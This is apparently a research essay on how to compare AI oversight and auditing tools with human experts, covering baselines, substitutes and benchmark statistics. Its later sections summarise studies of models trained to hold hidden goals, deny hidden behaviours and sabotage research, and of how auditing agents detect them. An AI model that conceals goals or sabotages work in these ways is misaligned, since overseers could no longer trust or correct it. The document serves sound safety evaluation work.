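Cost also influences which abilities evaluators test. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that few of their tasks penalize a single mistake, partly because less forgiving tasks would have made human baselines more expensive to collect. In monitoring, missing one fault may be enough to fail, so good results on forgiving tasks don't show that a tool can monitor reliably.

Tests of monitoring are also likely to be too short. If a real system develops one serious fault a week, an expert paid $120 an hour has to watch for 40 hours to encounter one, which costs $4,800. Measuring that expert's hit rate on 20 faults would cost $96,000. An evaluator can save nearly all of this by presenting 20 faults in an afternoon, but this removes the long quiet stretches in which an expert's attention might lapse. The shorter test may therefore overstate how well people monitor, and so understate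 the value of a tool whose performance doesn't decline during those stretches.

Testing experts on a stable system costs less because their training stays useful for longer. Evaluators therefore have good reason to choose a simulator or a frozen copy of a program, where every expert sees the same behaviour. But real overseers must handle new releases, which cause many of the faults.

Studies often test whoever is available. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run experiments on how AI affects people's performance. Most of the studies they discussed recruited through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches rather than sampling randomly from a defined group. Refusals can bias the results further. METR reports that its trial of AI's effect on software developers became unreliable because some developers declined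 to take part, or withheld work from the study, when they expected AI to speed that work up. Experts willing to work without AI may become hard to recruit for the same reason, and those who do agree may not be typical.

### Baselines that go out of date

An expert baseline, like a veteran's skill, goes out of date when the system changes. This can happen quickly even to tasks designed to stay fixed. In its January 2026 revision, METR changed 53 of the original 170 tasks, less than a year after publishing them. It revised the human time estimate for 26 of those, and for the other 27 it changed the task's definition but kept the old time. Keeping the old time is harmless if the change only corrected a scoring error, but not if it made the task easier.

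A $50,000 baseline that lasts six months costs $100,000 a year to maintain, though retraining experts who already know most of the system should be cheaper than starting again. An evaluator could also bring back one of the original experts to judge 50 logs from the new version. Comparing that expert's old and new scores removes the variance between experts, but each score has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so the difference has a standard error of about 8. The check would detect a 20-point drop, but a 10-point drop could easily be due to chance.

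## Substitutes for fully trained experts

When training would use up most of the budget, an evaluator can test people who need less training or replace some participants with software. A study that could afford four experts might afford 40 students. The larger group reduces random error but does not remove any systematic difference between students and experts, so the evaluator has to know how large that difference is.

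### A reactor that takes an hour to learn

The Rancor Microworld is a simplified simulator of a small nuclear reactor, developed by Idaho National Laboratory and the University of Idaho. It runs on a laptop, and one person controls the whole plant from a single screen. *Applications of the Rancor Microworld Nuclear Power Plant Simulator* (Lew, Ulrich and colleagues, 2017) reports that non-experts can learn to run it competently within an hour, whereas training a real operator usually takes at least 18 months.

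In *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration*, Park, Boring and colleagues (2022) compared 20 nuclear engineering students with 20 operators from Korean plants, 19 of them licensed. The students trained on Rancor for about three hours and the operators for about two. Each person then followed paper procedures through three routine scenarios, such as a start-up, and three involving a failure, such as a lost pump.

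The students made errors on about 0.9 percent of tasks and the operators on about 0.6 percent, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The students also reported a heavier workload and a poorer grasp of the situation. But the groups hardly differed in average time per task or in how often they used the controls. During routine operation, the operators mostly watched the core temperature, while the students divided their attention among the core temperature, control rods and power controls.

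The students and operators had similar error rates but made different kinds of error. Park, Boring and colleagues (2022) break down the errors from this experiment in *A Framework to Collect Human Reliability Analysis Data for Nuclear Power Plants*. The students did something incorrectly 74 times and the operators 38 times, but the operators left out a task 16 times and the students only four. Testing only the students would have suggested that people almost never skip steps on Rancor.

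Rancor also leaves out most of what makes monitoring hard. A Korean database of operators' errors on full-scale simulators covers 22 types of task, and the researchers could score only 12 of them on Rancor. The other ten include noticing an abnormality, diagnosing its cause and predicting what will happen next. The small gap between students and operators is therefore evidence about following procedures on a simple plant, but it provides very little evidence about who would catch an unfamiliar fault.

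Even experts perform differently on the simplified plant. On dynamic control tasks, the operators took a wrong action in 15 of 43 attempts on Rancor, compared with 9 of 556 in the full-scale database. Across task types, error rates in the two settings differed by a factor of up to about sixty. Park and colleagues intend Rancor to complement full-scale studies rather than replace them, and hope eventually to develop corrections for both the simpler plant and the less experienced people.

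Practice closes part of the gap between students and operators. Yang, Park and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation of Students’ Learning Effects*, had 16 students use Rancor in four sessions about two weeks apart. The students' error rate fell from 2.4 percent to 0.7 percent, close to the operators' level, but they still took about a third longer per task than the operators. They also rated their awareness of the situation far higher than the operators had rated theirs, which the researchers suspect was overconfidence.

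In their first session, these students made errors two and a half times as often as the students in the earlier experiment, who came from the same university department. This gap is larger than the one between the earlier students and the operators. An evaluator who treats student performance as a fixed level and adjusts it upwards to estimate expert performance would get very different estimates from the two groups.

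The NRC has tried a related approach, "equal but different", in which researchers simplify the task until novices find it about as demanding as experts find the real one. *Novices as Models of Expert Operators* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 students with 18 operators on the same simulator and found no significant difference in overall workload or in recordings of heart and brain activity, though the operators rated some aspects as less demanding on a second questionnaire. This supports using students to test whether a new display is tiring to use. But the comparison did not cover accuracy, and people who find a job equally tiring can differ in how many faults they miss.

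### Students who write software

Software engineering researchers have long debated whether students can stand in for professionals, because most of their experiments use students. In *Are Students Representatives of Professionals in Software Engineering Experiments?*, Salman, Misirli and Juristo (2015) compared the quality of code written by students at a university and professionals at a company. Both groups worked in their usual way and also tried test-driven development, in which a programmer writes the test before the code. Working as usual, the professionals wrote longer but less complex blocks of code. When both groups first tried test-driven development, they performed similarly.

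Students may be good substitutes for professionals when an experiment is about something new to everyone. For example, an evaluator could use students to measure how quickly people learn the menus of a new program for reading agent logs. Students would be less suitable for testing whether the program helps people find faults, because professionals' knowledge of the system that produced the logs would matter.

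*Empirical software engineering experts on the use of students and professionals in experiments* (Falessi et al., 2018) argues that neither students nor professionals are better participants in absolute terms, and that researchers should describe which part of the developer population their participants represent. This is a considered opinion rather than a measurement. Falessi and colleagues discussed the issue with other researchers and then surveyed them, and many disagreed with them about the drawbacks of using professionals. Their position fits what is known about system-specific knowledge. A student who has worked on a system for a year may be a better substitute for its overseer than a senior engineer who has never seen it.

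### Many people with no training

An evaluator can also recruit people with no relevant training and combine their answers. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues recruited more than 420 people online to answer questions from nine existing tests, which ranged from graduate-level science to spotting deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which newer models have since overtaken, answered the same questions.

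On the main set of 952 questions, individuals answered 43.5 percent correctly. Taking the majority answer of three people raised this to 49.9 percent, still well below the model's 68.9 percent.

Voting works only if individuals are right often enough. If three people answer yes-or-no questions independently, their majority is right 65 percent of the time when each is right 60 percent of the time, but only 35 percent of the time when each is right 40 percent of the time. In SHADE-Arena, a test about sabotage by AI agents and the closest of the tests to monitoring, individuals scored 43.8 percent and the majority 42.2 percent, so adding more untrained people would probably not have come close to matching an expert.

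Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the questions on which the model was least confident. When participants saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations, their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, about the same as the model's own 37.7 percent. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, a gain that could be chance. People are most useful as overseers when the model is wrong, so this kind of help did little for oversight.

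Using confidence to choose between the person's answer and the model's raised the model's score by only 0.4 points, and the study was far too small to detect an effect of that size. Choosing perfectly every time would have added at most 8.9 points, because the model was wrong and the majority right on only 8.9 percent of questions. Experts might well have correctly answered more of the questions the model got wrong, but Xu and colleagues tested no experts. Their figures are therefore a baseline for the general public and can't be used to estimate how far experts would have outscored it.

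### Specialists who can only rule out a cause

Some experts can tell that an answer is wrong but cannot supply the right one. A database engineer may not know what caused an outage but be sure that it was not the database. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show how to measure a tool's accuracy from such rejections, which they call complementary labels.

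Suppose every outage has exactly one of four causes: the database, the network, storage or a code change. The evaluator has one specialist for each cause. For each outage, the evaluator picks a specialist at random and asks whether the cause lies in that person's area. A "yes" identifies the cause, while a "no" rules out one of the three wrong answers, each equally likely to be the one ruled out.

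A tool that names the right cause never names one that a specialist has correctly ruled out. If it names a wrong cause, there is a one-in-three chance that this is the cause the specialist ruled out. The evaluator therefore catches about a third of the tool's mistakes and can multiply by three to estimate the total. If specialists rule out a cause in 200 outages and the tool named that same cause in 20 of them, it was caught in 10 percent of cases. Its estimated error rate is 30 percent and its estimated accuracy 70 percent. With K possible answers, the formula is

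accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

where q is the share of cases in which the tool avoided the rejected answer. Here that is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions.

It is also less precise than an estimate from full answers. To match the precision of a given number of full answers, the evaluator needs

1 + (K − 2)/accuracy

times as many rejections. For a tool with 70 percent accuracy, that is 3.9 times as many with four possible causes and 12.4 times as many with ten. The "yes" answers help, and Yin and colleagues give formulas for combining the two kinds of evidence.

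Choosing the specialist at random is essential. If the evaluator sends each outage to whichever specialist seems most relevant, the causes that specialists reject will mostly be plausible ones. The tool probably tends to name plausible causes too, so the evaluator would catch more than a third of its mistakes and underestimate its accuracy. The calculation also triples the effect of specialists' own errors. If each of them wrongly rejected 5 percent of the outages that did belong to their area, the estimate would fall from 70 to about 67 percent.

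The assumption of a single cause may be the hardest to satisfy. In Cloudflare's outage, database specialists and bot-detection specialists could both reasonably have answered "yes". The method suits questions with a fixed list of separate answers much better than open-ended diagnosis.

Evaluators use these specialists' judgments in place of an answer key to score the tool, whereas students or untrained volunteers do the same task as the tool so that their results can be compared. Scoring the tool against specialists shows how accurate it is, but not how accurate a person who understood the whole system would be.

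### AI agents in place of human testers

Evaluators can have human auditors try a tool, such as a program for searching a model's training data, to see whether it helps them. These tests are slow, and each auditor can search for a given hidden problem only once.

In 2025 Anthropic proposed using AI agents instead of human experts to evaluate auditing tools. It had built agents that audit other models, for example by looking for a hidden goal that researchers had trained into them. Human auditors vary in skill, but many copies of an agent can start from exactly the same state, half of them with the tool and half without. If a tool raises the success rate from 20 to 40 percent, an evaluator needs about 80 attempts in each condition to have a good chance of detecting the improvement. Running that many attempts is easy with agents, whereas Anthropic considers it nearly impossible to recruit enough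 human experts for statistically meaningful results. Its comparisons showed that searching the training data and inspecting the model's internal workings were both key to finding the hidden goal.

Anthropic also gives the main objection, which is that its results are limited evidence of which tools would help people. Some of its agents' failures resembled those of human auditors, but the agents also struggled with things that people find easy, such as keeping track of a long investigation. A tool that keeps notes might greatly help such an agent but do nothing for an auditor who already takes notes. Newer agents may keep track better, but they will have other weaknesses, and the tools that help them most may change again.

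Repeating the test does not answer this objection, because 80 runs of one agent are like 80 cases judged by one engineer. They show precisely how that agent performs with the tool, but not how much it differs from a person. The results are most useful when the intended user is also an agent, since the evaluator is then testing the user directly. When the intended users are people, agents can narrow ten possible tools to two or three worth testing with experts, but they may discard one that only people would have found useful.

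### Which comparisons carry over

Substitutes are more reliable for some comparisons between conditions than for measuring absolute levels of skill. Suppose students make more errors than experts with both an old display and a new one, but the new one reduces errors for both groups. An experiment with students will still show which display is better. The comparison fails when expertise changes how people respond to the display.

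The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues fits the rule. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy by 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers and by 37 among very experienced readers. Testing only the inexperienced readers would have correctly shown that wrong suggestions do serious harm, but it would have overstated the effect on experts' accuracy.

On Rancor, both groups completed tasks faster after a failure than in routine operation. The students' average time fell from about 5.6 to 4.7 seconds per task, and the operators' from about 6.2 to 3.4. A study using only students would have found the right direction of change but less than a third of its size. It would have been more misleading about the link between workload and errors. Students who reported a heavier workload clearly made more errors (a correlation of 0.49), while among the operators the link was weak and could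 have been chance (0.17).

In the most direct test, Yang, Park and colleagues (2023) studied 36 students and 36 operators on Rancor and on a more complicated simulator (*Comparison of Error Rate Depending on Operator Expertise and Simulator Complexity*).

| | Rancor | More complicated simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Students' error rate | 0.95% | 1.68% |
| Operators' error rate | 0.59% | 0.51% |

The extra complexity clearly increased the students' errors but had no detectable effect on the operators', and this difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.021). A designer who tested only students would have concluded that the simpler plant prevents errors, even though it made no measurable difference to the operators.

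This result counts against the rule, but it is uncertain. In an earlier paper, *Experimental Analysis of the Effects of Simulator Complexity on Human Performance*, Yang, Park and colleagues (2021) also tested 36 operators, apparently the same people, and reported that they made significantly more errors on the complicated simulator. The later paper does not explain why its result differs. If the earlier analysis is right, the students' results did show the effect in the right direction.

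The evidence therefore supports using substitutes to learn which of two conditions is better, but gives much less reason to trust the size of the difference. Even the direction is doubtful when experts have learned to cope with what the evaluator is changing, such as a complicated plant. An evaluator can check this with only three experts by having them and 40 students work in both conditions. If all three experts improve along with the students, that is only mild support, since it would happen by chance one time in eight. If one of them reliably gets worse, the evaluator should find out why before applying the students' result to experts.

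## Comparing automated oversight tools with experts

An evaluator comparing a tool with experts, or with people standing in for them, has to decide how much information and time to give each. Suppose an engineer and a tool both look for the causes of 50 past outages. The tool gets the logs, a history of configuration changes and 20 minutes of computing per outage. The engineer gets only the logs and five minutes per outage. If the tool finds more causes, the evaluator cannot tell whether its lead comes from the configuration history, the extra time or better diagnosis.

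### What a fair comparison needs

The experts and the automated tool should have the same information, time and access to other tools, and should be scored the same way. The experts should also have a reason to try hard. Meeting these conditions involves some awkward choices.

Comparing tools with experts on equal information is difficult because finding the right information is part of an expert's job. The LessWrong post *how good are slop vestigators* introduces MessageBoardAuditBench, a benchmark based on researchers' investigation of a message board that OpenAI's agents were using on an obscure German wiki. The benchmark gives AI agents the logs the researchers published and checks how many of the findings in the researchers' report they reproduce. One commenter points out that when METR investigated OpenAI's agents, much of the difficulty seemed to lie in noticing that the first batch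 of data was incomplete and asking for more. Agents that start with a finished set of logs don't have to do this work.

Whether a model outperforms an expert can depend on the time limit. On the same benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29 percent with ten minutes, 38.8 percent with half an hour and 48.6 percent with two hours. An expert who scored 40 percent would beat the model at the first two limits and lose at the third. An evaluator who asks experts for a provisional answer after 10, 30 and 120 minutes can compare them with the model at each point without testing anyone twice. Equal time limits don't make the costs equal, because an hour of an expert's time usually costs much more than an hour of a model's.

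Giving experts the same tools as a model can put the experts at a disadvantage. An engineer who normally clicks through graphs will be slower with the text commands that suit a model, and may miss cues that the usual display makes obvious. Identical tools are better for testing who reasons better from the same evidence, but a company deciding whom to rely on needs to compare the two sides using the tools each would have in practice. When access is unequal, the result is easier to interpret if the side with more access does worse. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 human auditors with AI models. Only the humans could run experiments, so better access does not explain the best models' higher scores, though chance still might.

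There is less reason to compromise on scoring. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* advises evaluators always to use the same criteria and graders, but allows different prompts when the aim is to measure each model's best performance. Tools and experts must also be allowed the same number of guesses. If a tool may name ten possible causes and gets credit when any of them is right, an expert who may name only one is taking a harder test.

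Low motivation can reduce experts' scores but not a model's. METR's contractors often gave up early because other tasks paid better. An evaluator can pay experts for correct answers and put a few easy cases near the end of the session to check whether their effort has dropped. If the experts start missing those cases, their scores understate what they can do.

Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines against a checklist and found that readers often cannot verify any of this. *HumanVQA* (2026) reports a similar audit of 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images. Of these, 49 had a human baseline and 47 gave it a numeric score. Only one stated a time limit for the participants, and only one gave their screen resolution.

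Better reporting of human baselines would take only a paragraph. The standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), written for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the evaluator recruited them, what resources they had and how their test differed from the model's. An evaluator with no human baseline has to explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

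### Selection and second attempts in StoreBench

*StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) compared seven AI models with 11 people at running a simulated online clothing shop. The operator has to notice failing suppliers and unannounced drops in demand, but this is not a monitoring task. The people were contractors who reported experience in e-commerce, which the researchers did not verify. They had the same 29 tools and limit on the number of operations as the models. There were 33 scenarios (11 tasks in three versions each), with each run scored from 0 to 1. The people averaged 0.708 and the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averaged 0.700, so Raghuvanshi and colleagues conclude that human experts outscore every model.

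However, DeepSeek's average covers three attempts at every scenario, with no selection by score, while the human average uses one selected result per scenario. The researchers replaced three of the 36 runs that people completed. In two cases the same person tried again after coaching, and in the third a different person took over after a technical fault affected the first run.

If the earliest completed run counts in every scenario, the human average falls to 0.656, below both DeepSeek and Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 0.668. Replacing the runs in three of the 33 scenarios therefore raised the human average by 0.052, which requires an average increase of about 0.57 in those three, more than half the scale. Discarding a run spoiled by a fault is reasonable, but coaching people after a bad run is harder to defend when no model got the same help.

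The choice of people also affected the result. Raghuvanshi and colleagues gave later scenarios preferentially to participants who had done well, so one person supplied ten of the 33 results and four people supplied one each. Fifteen people started at least one run, but four of them contributed nothing to the final score. A company would also give more work to its best operators, but the result then doesn't reflect how a typical contractor would perform. The person with ten results does not seem to have inflated the average, since weighting all 11 people equally gives 0.724.

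The people were also at a disadvantage because they worked through an interface built to match the models' tools instead of the shop software they knew. Raghuvanshi and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why a simple scripted program, which scored 0.764, beat them. The agent software used to run the models may matter just as much. DeepSeek scored 0.976 with different agent software in a separate test lasting a simulated year, but the length of the task also changed, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the software.

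Even without these problems, the lead of 0.008 would mean very little, because the human scores had a standard deviation of 0.16 across scenarios, which gives their average a standard error of about 0.16/√33, or 0.028. StoreBench therefore shows that these contractors and the best model performed at roughly the same level, and their order depends on which runs count. Readers can work this out only because Raghuvanshi and colleagues describe their selection in an appendix. Most benchmarks disclose much less.

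### ARFBench and its four human participants

*ARFBench* (Xie, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) is closer to monitoring. Its 750 multiple-choice questions are based on 63 real incidents at Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software. When Datadog's engineers respond to an incident, they share graphs of measurements such as error counts and discuss them in a chat. A language model used these graphs and discussions to draft the questions and answers, which the researchers then checked and corrected. The questions ask, for example, whether a graph contains an anomaly, when it began, or whether an anomaly in one graph came before an anomaly in another.

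Four researchers from Datadog answered a random quarter of the questions, 188 in all. Two were experts in monitoring software and two were not. Each first had to score at least 90 percent on 16 practice questions.

| | All 750 questions | The 188 questions that people answered |
|---|---|---|
| Domain experts (average of two) | not tested | 72.7% |
| Non-domain experts (average of two) | not tested | 69.7% |
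| GPT-5 | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| Datadog's own model | 63.9% | 68.6% |

The main results compare the human scores on 188 questions with the models' scores on all 750, which puts GPT-5 ten points behind the domain experts. But the paper also reports that GPT-5 missed 58 of the 188, so it got 69.1 percent of them right. On the same questions, the gap is only 3.6 points. The people happened to get questions that were easier than average, at least for the models.

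The models' scores come with 95 percent confidence intervals (59.2 to 66.1 percent for GPT-5 on all 750 questions), but the human scores do not. A rough interval is easy to calculate. One person who gets 72.7 percent of 188 questions right has a standard error of 3.2 points. Averaging two people reduces this, but by less than it would if they missed different questions. Both experts missed 23 of the 188. If they were about equally accurate, the standard error of their average is

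SE = √((v + c) / (2 × 188))

where v is the variance of a single answer, 0.727 × 0.273 = 0.198, and c is the covariance between the two experts' answers, 23/188 − 0.273² = 0.048. This gives 2.6 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 68 to 78 percent. The non-domain experts' score has a similar error, which gives an interval of about 65 to 75 percent.

Chance alone could therefore explain the domain experts' three-point lead over the non-domain experts, and their lead over GPT-5. These intervals also account only for chance in which questions were chosen, not which experts were tested. If experts differ by 6 points, as the radiologists in the mammogram study did, testing two of them adds an error of 6/√2, or 4.2 points. The interval for domain experts in general then widens to between 63 and 82 percent. It should probably be wider, because many of the questions come from the same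 incidents.

The test may also have given experts little chance to use their expertise. To protect confidential information, Xie and colleagues replaced the names of services with general descriptions such as "a specific PostgreSQL service", so people who knew how a service normally behaved could not use that knowledge. The questions tested general knowledge of the field and careful reading of graphs, which may be why the two pairs of people did about equally well.

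The easiest questions ask only whether an anomaly is present. GPT-5 got 82.0 percent of these right, but always answering "yes" would have scored 84.7 percent, because nearly all the graphs came from incidents. In ordinary monitoring nearly all graphs are normal, so a good score on these questions is weak evidence that a tool would work as an alarm. Xie and colleagues partly address this by also reporting a measure that penalises always giving the most common answer.

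Neither the people nor the models worked under ideal conditions. The people could not zoom in on the graphs or query the data, and Xie and colleagues think that these restrictions and boredom caused some of the people's mistakes. The models could write only a limited amount, though a looser limit gave similar results. GPT-5 is also old now. The newer OpenAI model in the paper, GPT-5.4, scored 61.3 percent, no better than GPT-5, but OpenAI has since released much stronger models. ARFBench's scores therefore don't show how well current tools perform.

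### Whether models and experts complement each other

Xie and colleagues also argue that models and experts have complementary strengths. They imagine a perfect judge who sees one domain expert's answer and one model's answer and picks the right one whenever either is right. This combination scores 87.2 percent, which they call "a new superhuman frontier".

But a perfect judge makes almost any second opinion look valuable. On average, the domain experts missed about 51 of the 188 questions. Random guessing would get about 11 of those right, and the judge would choose the guess over the expert's answer on exactly those 11. A perfect judge can also choose between two experts' answers, as the following table shows.

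| Answers available to the perfect judge | Questions that everyone missed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One expert and a random guess | about 40 | about 79% |
| One expert and one model | 24 | 87.2% |
| Two experts | 23 | 87.8% |
| Two experts and GPT-5 | 12 | 93.6% |

Two people with this judge do slightly better than the "superhuman" pair. The gain comes mostly from having a second competent answer, whoever provides it.

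The model's mistakes overlap with an expert's about as much as another expert's do. If their mistakes were unrelated, GPT-5 and an expert would miss about 16 of the same questions, but they missed 24. Two experts would miss about 14 of the same questions, but they missed 23. The paper names the model in the pair as GPT-5 in one place and as Datadog's own model in another, which hardly changes the calculation.

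The claim still has some support. GPT-5 correctly answered 11 of the 23 questions that both experts got wrong, compared with about five expected from guessing. The models and the experts also seem to make some different mistakes. Both experts missed that two graphs covered different days, which the models identified. On another question, GPT-5 treated a flat line as a sign that nothing was wrong, while the experts recognised that gaps in the line were the failure. Using a model as a second reader is also far cheaper than using another expert.

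The benefit of combining people's answers with a model's depends on someone being able to tell which answer is right. In practice, an engineer who disagrees with a model has no perfect judge to ask. When Xu and colleagues used confidence to choose between people's answers and a model's, they gained almost nothing. To show that a model helps experts, an evaluator has to let experts see the model's answers and measure their final decisions.

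### Auditing games that people can play only once

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another group or an AI agent tries to find it. Anthropic first ran such a game with teams of human researchers, using a model that had learned to pursue a secret goal. In July 2025, it reported how its auditing agents did on the same model.

A single agent found the goal in 13 percent of attempts and often fixated on its first ideas. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Extra attempts alone can produce an increase this large. Four independent attempts with a 13 percent success rate have a 43 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.87⁴), though somebody still has to recognise the right answer among the four. A team of people also pools its ideas, so it is probably fairer to compare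 a team with the 42 percent figure and a person working alone with the 13 percent figure. Both figures may overstate how well the agents would do on an unfamiliar model, because Anthropic also used this game while developing them.

A person cannot play the same game twice, because they would already know the goal they are supposed to find, whereas an agent can start afresh each time. Researchers can therefore measure the agents' success rate very precisely by repeating the game, while each human team adds only one success or failure. If three of five teams won, the 95 percent confidence interval for the human success rate would run from 15 to 95 percent. The agents' 42 percent would fall well inside that range, so the comparison could not show whether agents or people were better.

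More teams would narrow that interval, but they would all be looking for the same hidden goal. Some hidden goals are much easier to find than others, so the result for one is weak evidence about the rest. There may be several teams but only one case here, the reverse of the engineer who judges 200 logs.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and to deny it when asked. An auditing agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It found the behaviour about 37 percent of the time with only ordinary conversation, and more than half the time with the best tools. The agent could submit up to ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right, so a fair comparison would allow a person ten guesses too.

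Each set of tools went through 896 audits, but these were not independent tests, because they covered 14 behaviours and success depended heavily on the behaviour. In one group of models, for example, a single tool raised the detection of opposition to AI regulation from 0 to 88 percent. How well the results carry over to other flaws depends more on the behaviours tested than on the number of audits.

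Each human auditor could use only a small part of this benchmark. Four models share each behaviour, so an auditor who finds it in one of them has a large advantage with the other three. Each auditor can therefore do at most 14 useful audits, and by the tenth would have a good idea of what kinds of behaviour the researchers tend to plant. An evaluator could give each of 14 experts a different behaviour, but then a low score might mean either a weak expert or a hard behaviour. Having every expert investigate several behaviours, in different orders, would help to separate the two.

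AuditBench also shows why it is risky to test a tool apart from the agent that uses it. Some tools reliably produced evidence of the hidden behaviour, yet the agent did no better with them. It used them too rarely, followed false leads or failed to draw the right conclusion from the evidence.

### One auditor working with an agent

A human and an agent can also take the test together. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic without hiding it, and added two harmless models. An auditing agent tested all five and wrote reports. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly, which someone tossing a coin for each model would do one time in 32.

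The agent's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, but averaging over thousands of transcripts hid it. Bowman found this evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Reading all of the roughly 2,100 transcripts in two hours would have allowed about three seconds for each, so the success depended on both the agent's sorting and Bowman's reading.

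This is good evidence that the combination can work, and it shows a specific weakness in the agent's reports that Anthropic could fix. It is weaker evidence that human auditors in general are needed, because the only auditor knew these audits very well and nobody else worked from the same reports. The harmless models also behaved worse than Anthropic's released ones. Treutlein and colleagues note that the agent's scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs if the harmless models had behaved as well as the released ones.

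### Comparing whole procedures by their outcomes

A Swedish trial avoided many of these problems by comparing two procedures for breast cancer screening. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists working with AI or by two radiologists without it (Gommers and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*). Radiologists did not compete with the software on a set of test images, and the researchers did not need to equalize tools or time, because those differences were part of the comparison.

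The trial also assessed screening without relying on an expert's opinion of each image. Missed cancers often cause symptoms later, so the researchers counted cancers that doctors diagnosed before the next screening. These were 12 percent less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and caused no more false alarms. According to ecancer, earlier results showed that radiologists' reading work fell by 44 percent.

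Suppose that 100 women in the group without AI had cancer, and that screening found 74 of the cases while 26 appeared before the next screening. In an equally large group with AI, a 12 percent reduction means that 23 appeared later, and a detection rate of 80.5 percent then implies that screening found about 95. AI-supported screening found 21 more cancers, but only three fewer appeared before the next screening. Many of the other 18 may be cancers that doctors would otherwise have found years later, when treatment is harder. Some may have been growing so slowly that they would never have harmed anyone. A higher detection rate therefore doesn't prove that patients benefit to the same degree, and only longer follow-up can show how much they do.

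The result also applies only to the whole procedure as used in the participating clinics. It does not show whether the AI alone reads mammograms better than a radiologist, or whether it would help in a country where only one radiologist normally reads each image. These gaps matter less than the outcomes to a health service deciding whether to adopt the same procedure.

A software company could run a similar trial by randomly choosing which incidents its engineers handle with a diagnostic tool, then comparing repair times. The main obstacle is that the trial would need many incidents, because repair times vary a lot. If their standard deviation is about as large as their average, the company would need about 390 incidents in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 20 percent reduction. Few companies have 780 serious outages to study, so most would have to include minor ones, on which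 engineers may need the tool least.

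## Using expert judgments as the answer key

Repair times and later diagnoses let an evaluator score a tool without relying on anyone's opinion. Many faults in an AI agent's work leave no such evidence. In the fruit-fly analysis, for example, only people reading the run could tell something was wrong. In such cases, evaluators often use an expert's labels as the answer key, although the expert is sometimes wrong.

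### How an expert's errors change the score

Suppose each case is a yes-or-no question, such as whether a log contains a fault. The expert is right with probability p and the tool with probability q. They agree when both are right, and also when both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. If their errors are independent,

agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If tools are scored against the answers of an expert who is right 85 percent of the time, a perfect tool scores 85 percent. A tool that is right 95 percent of the time scores 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.05, or 81.5 percent. The expert's errors shrink the gap between tools by a factor of 2p − 1, where p is the expert's accuracy, so the factor is 0.7. A 5-point lead therefore becomes 3.5 points and takes more cases to detect.

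An expert's errors and a tool's errors are often correlated. Both may rely on the same misleading cue, such as tests that pass on faulty code, or the tool's makers may have trained it on that expert's earlier labels. Shared errors raise the tool's score, as this table shows for the same expert.

| Tool's true accuracy | Score with independent errors | Score if the errors overlap as much as possible |
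|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | 85% |
| 95% | 81.5% | 90% |
| 85% | 74.5% | 100% |
| 80% | 71% | 95% |

When an expert's judgments are the answer key, a tool that makes all the expert's mistakes and a few of its own can outscore a perfect tool by 10 points. Some overlap in mistakes is normal, and GPT-5 and the domain experts showed some on ARFBench.

When faults are rare, a tool can have a high agreement rate with an expert even if the expert's labels are a very poor answer key. In the earlier set of 1,000 logs with 20 faults, an expert with a hit rate of 80 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent would mark 65 logs as faulty, 16 correctly and 49 wrongly. A perfect tool would flag only the 20 real faults and agree with the expert on 94.7 percent of the logs. But measured against the expert's labels, its hit rate would be only 16 out of 65, or 25 percent, and four of its correct flags would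 count as false alarms.

### Finding the decisive error in an agent's log

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset for testing whether language models can find the cause of a failed run. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. Three experts in AI agents looked for the decisive error in each failure, the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. They sometimes had to visit every website an agent had opened to see whether the missing information was there.

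The three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours labeling the failures, or about 27 minutes per failure. At $120 an hour, their time would cost about $10,000. They were still unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their labels. They divided the logs among themselves and discussed the uncertain ones until all three agreed. When an expert felt sure of a label, a colleague checked it only in the final round and could already see the expert's answer.

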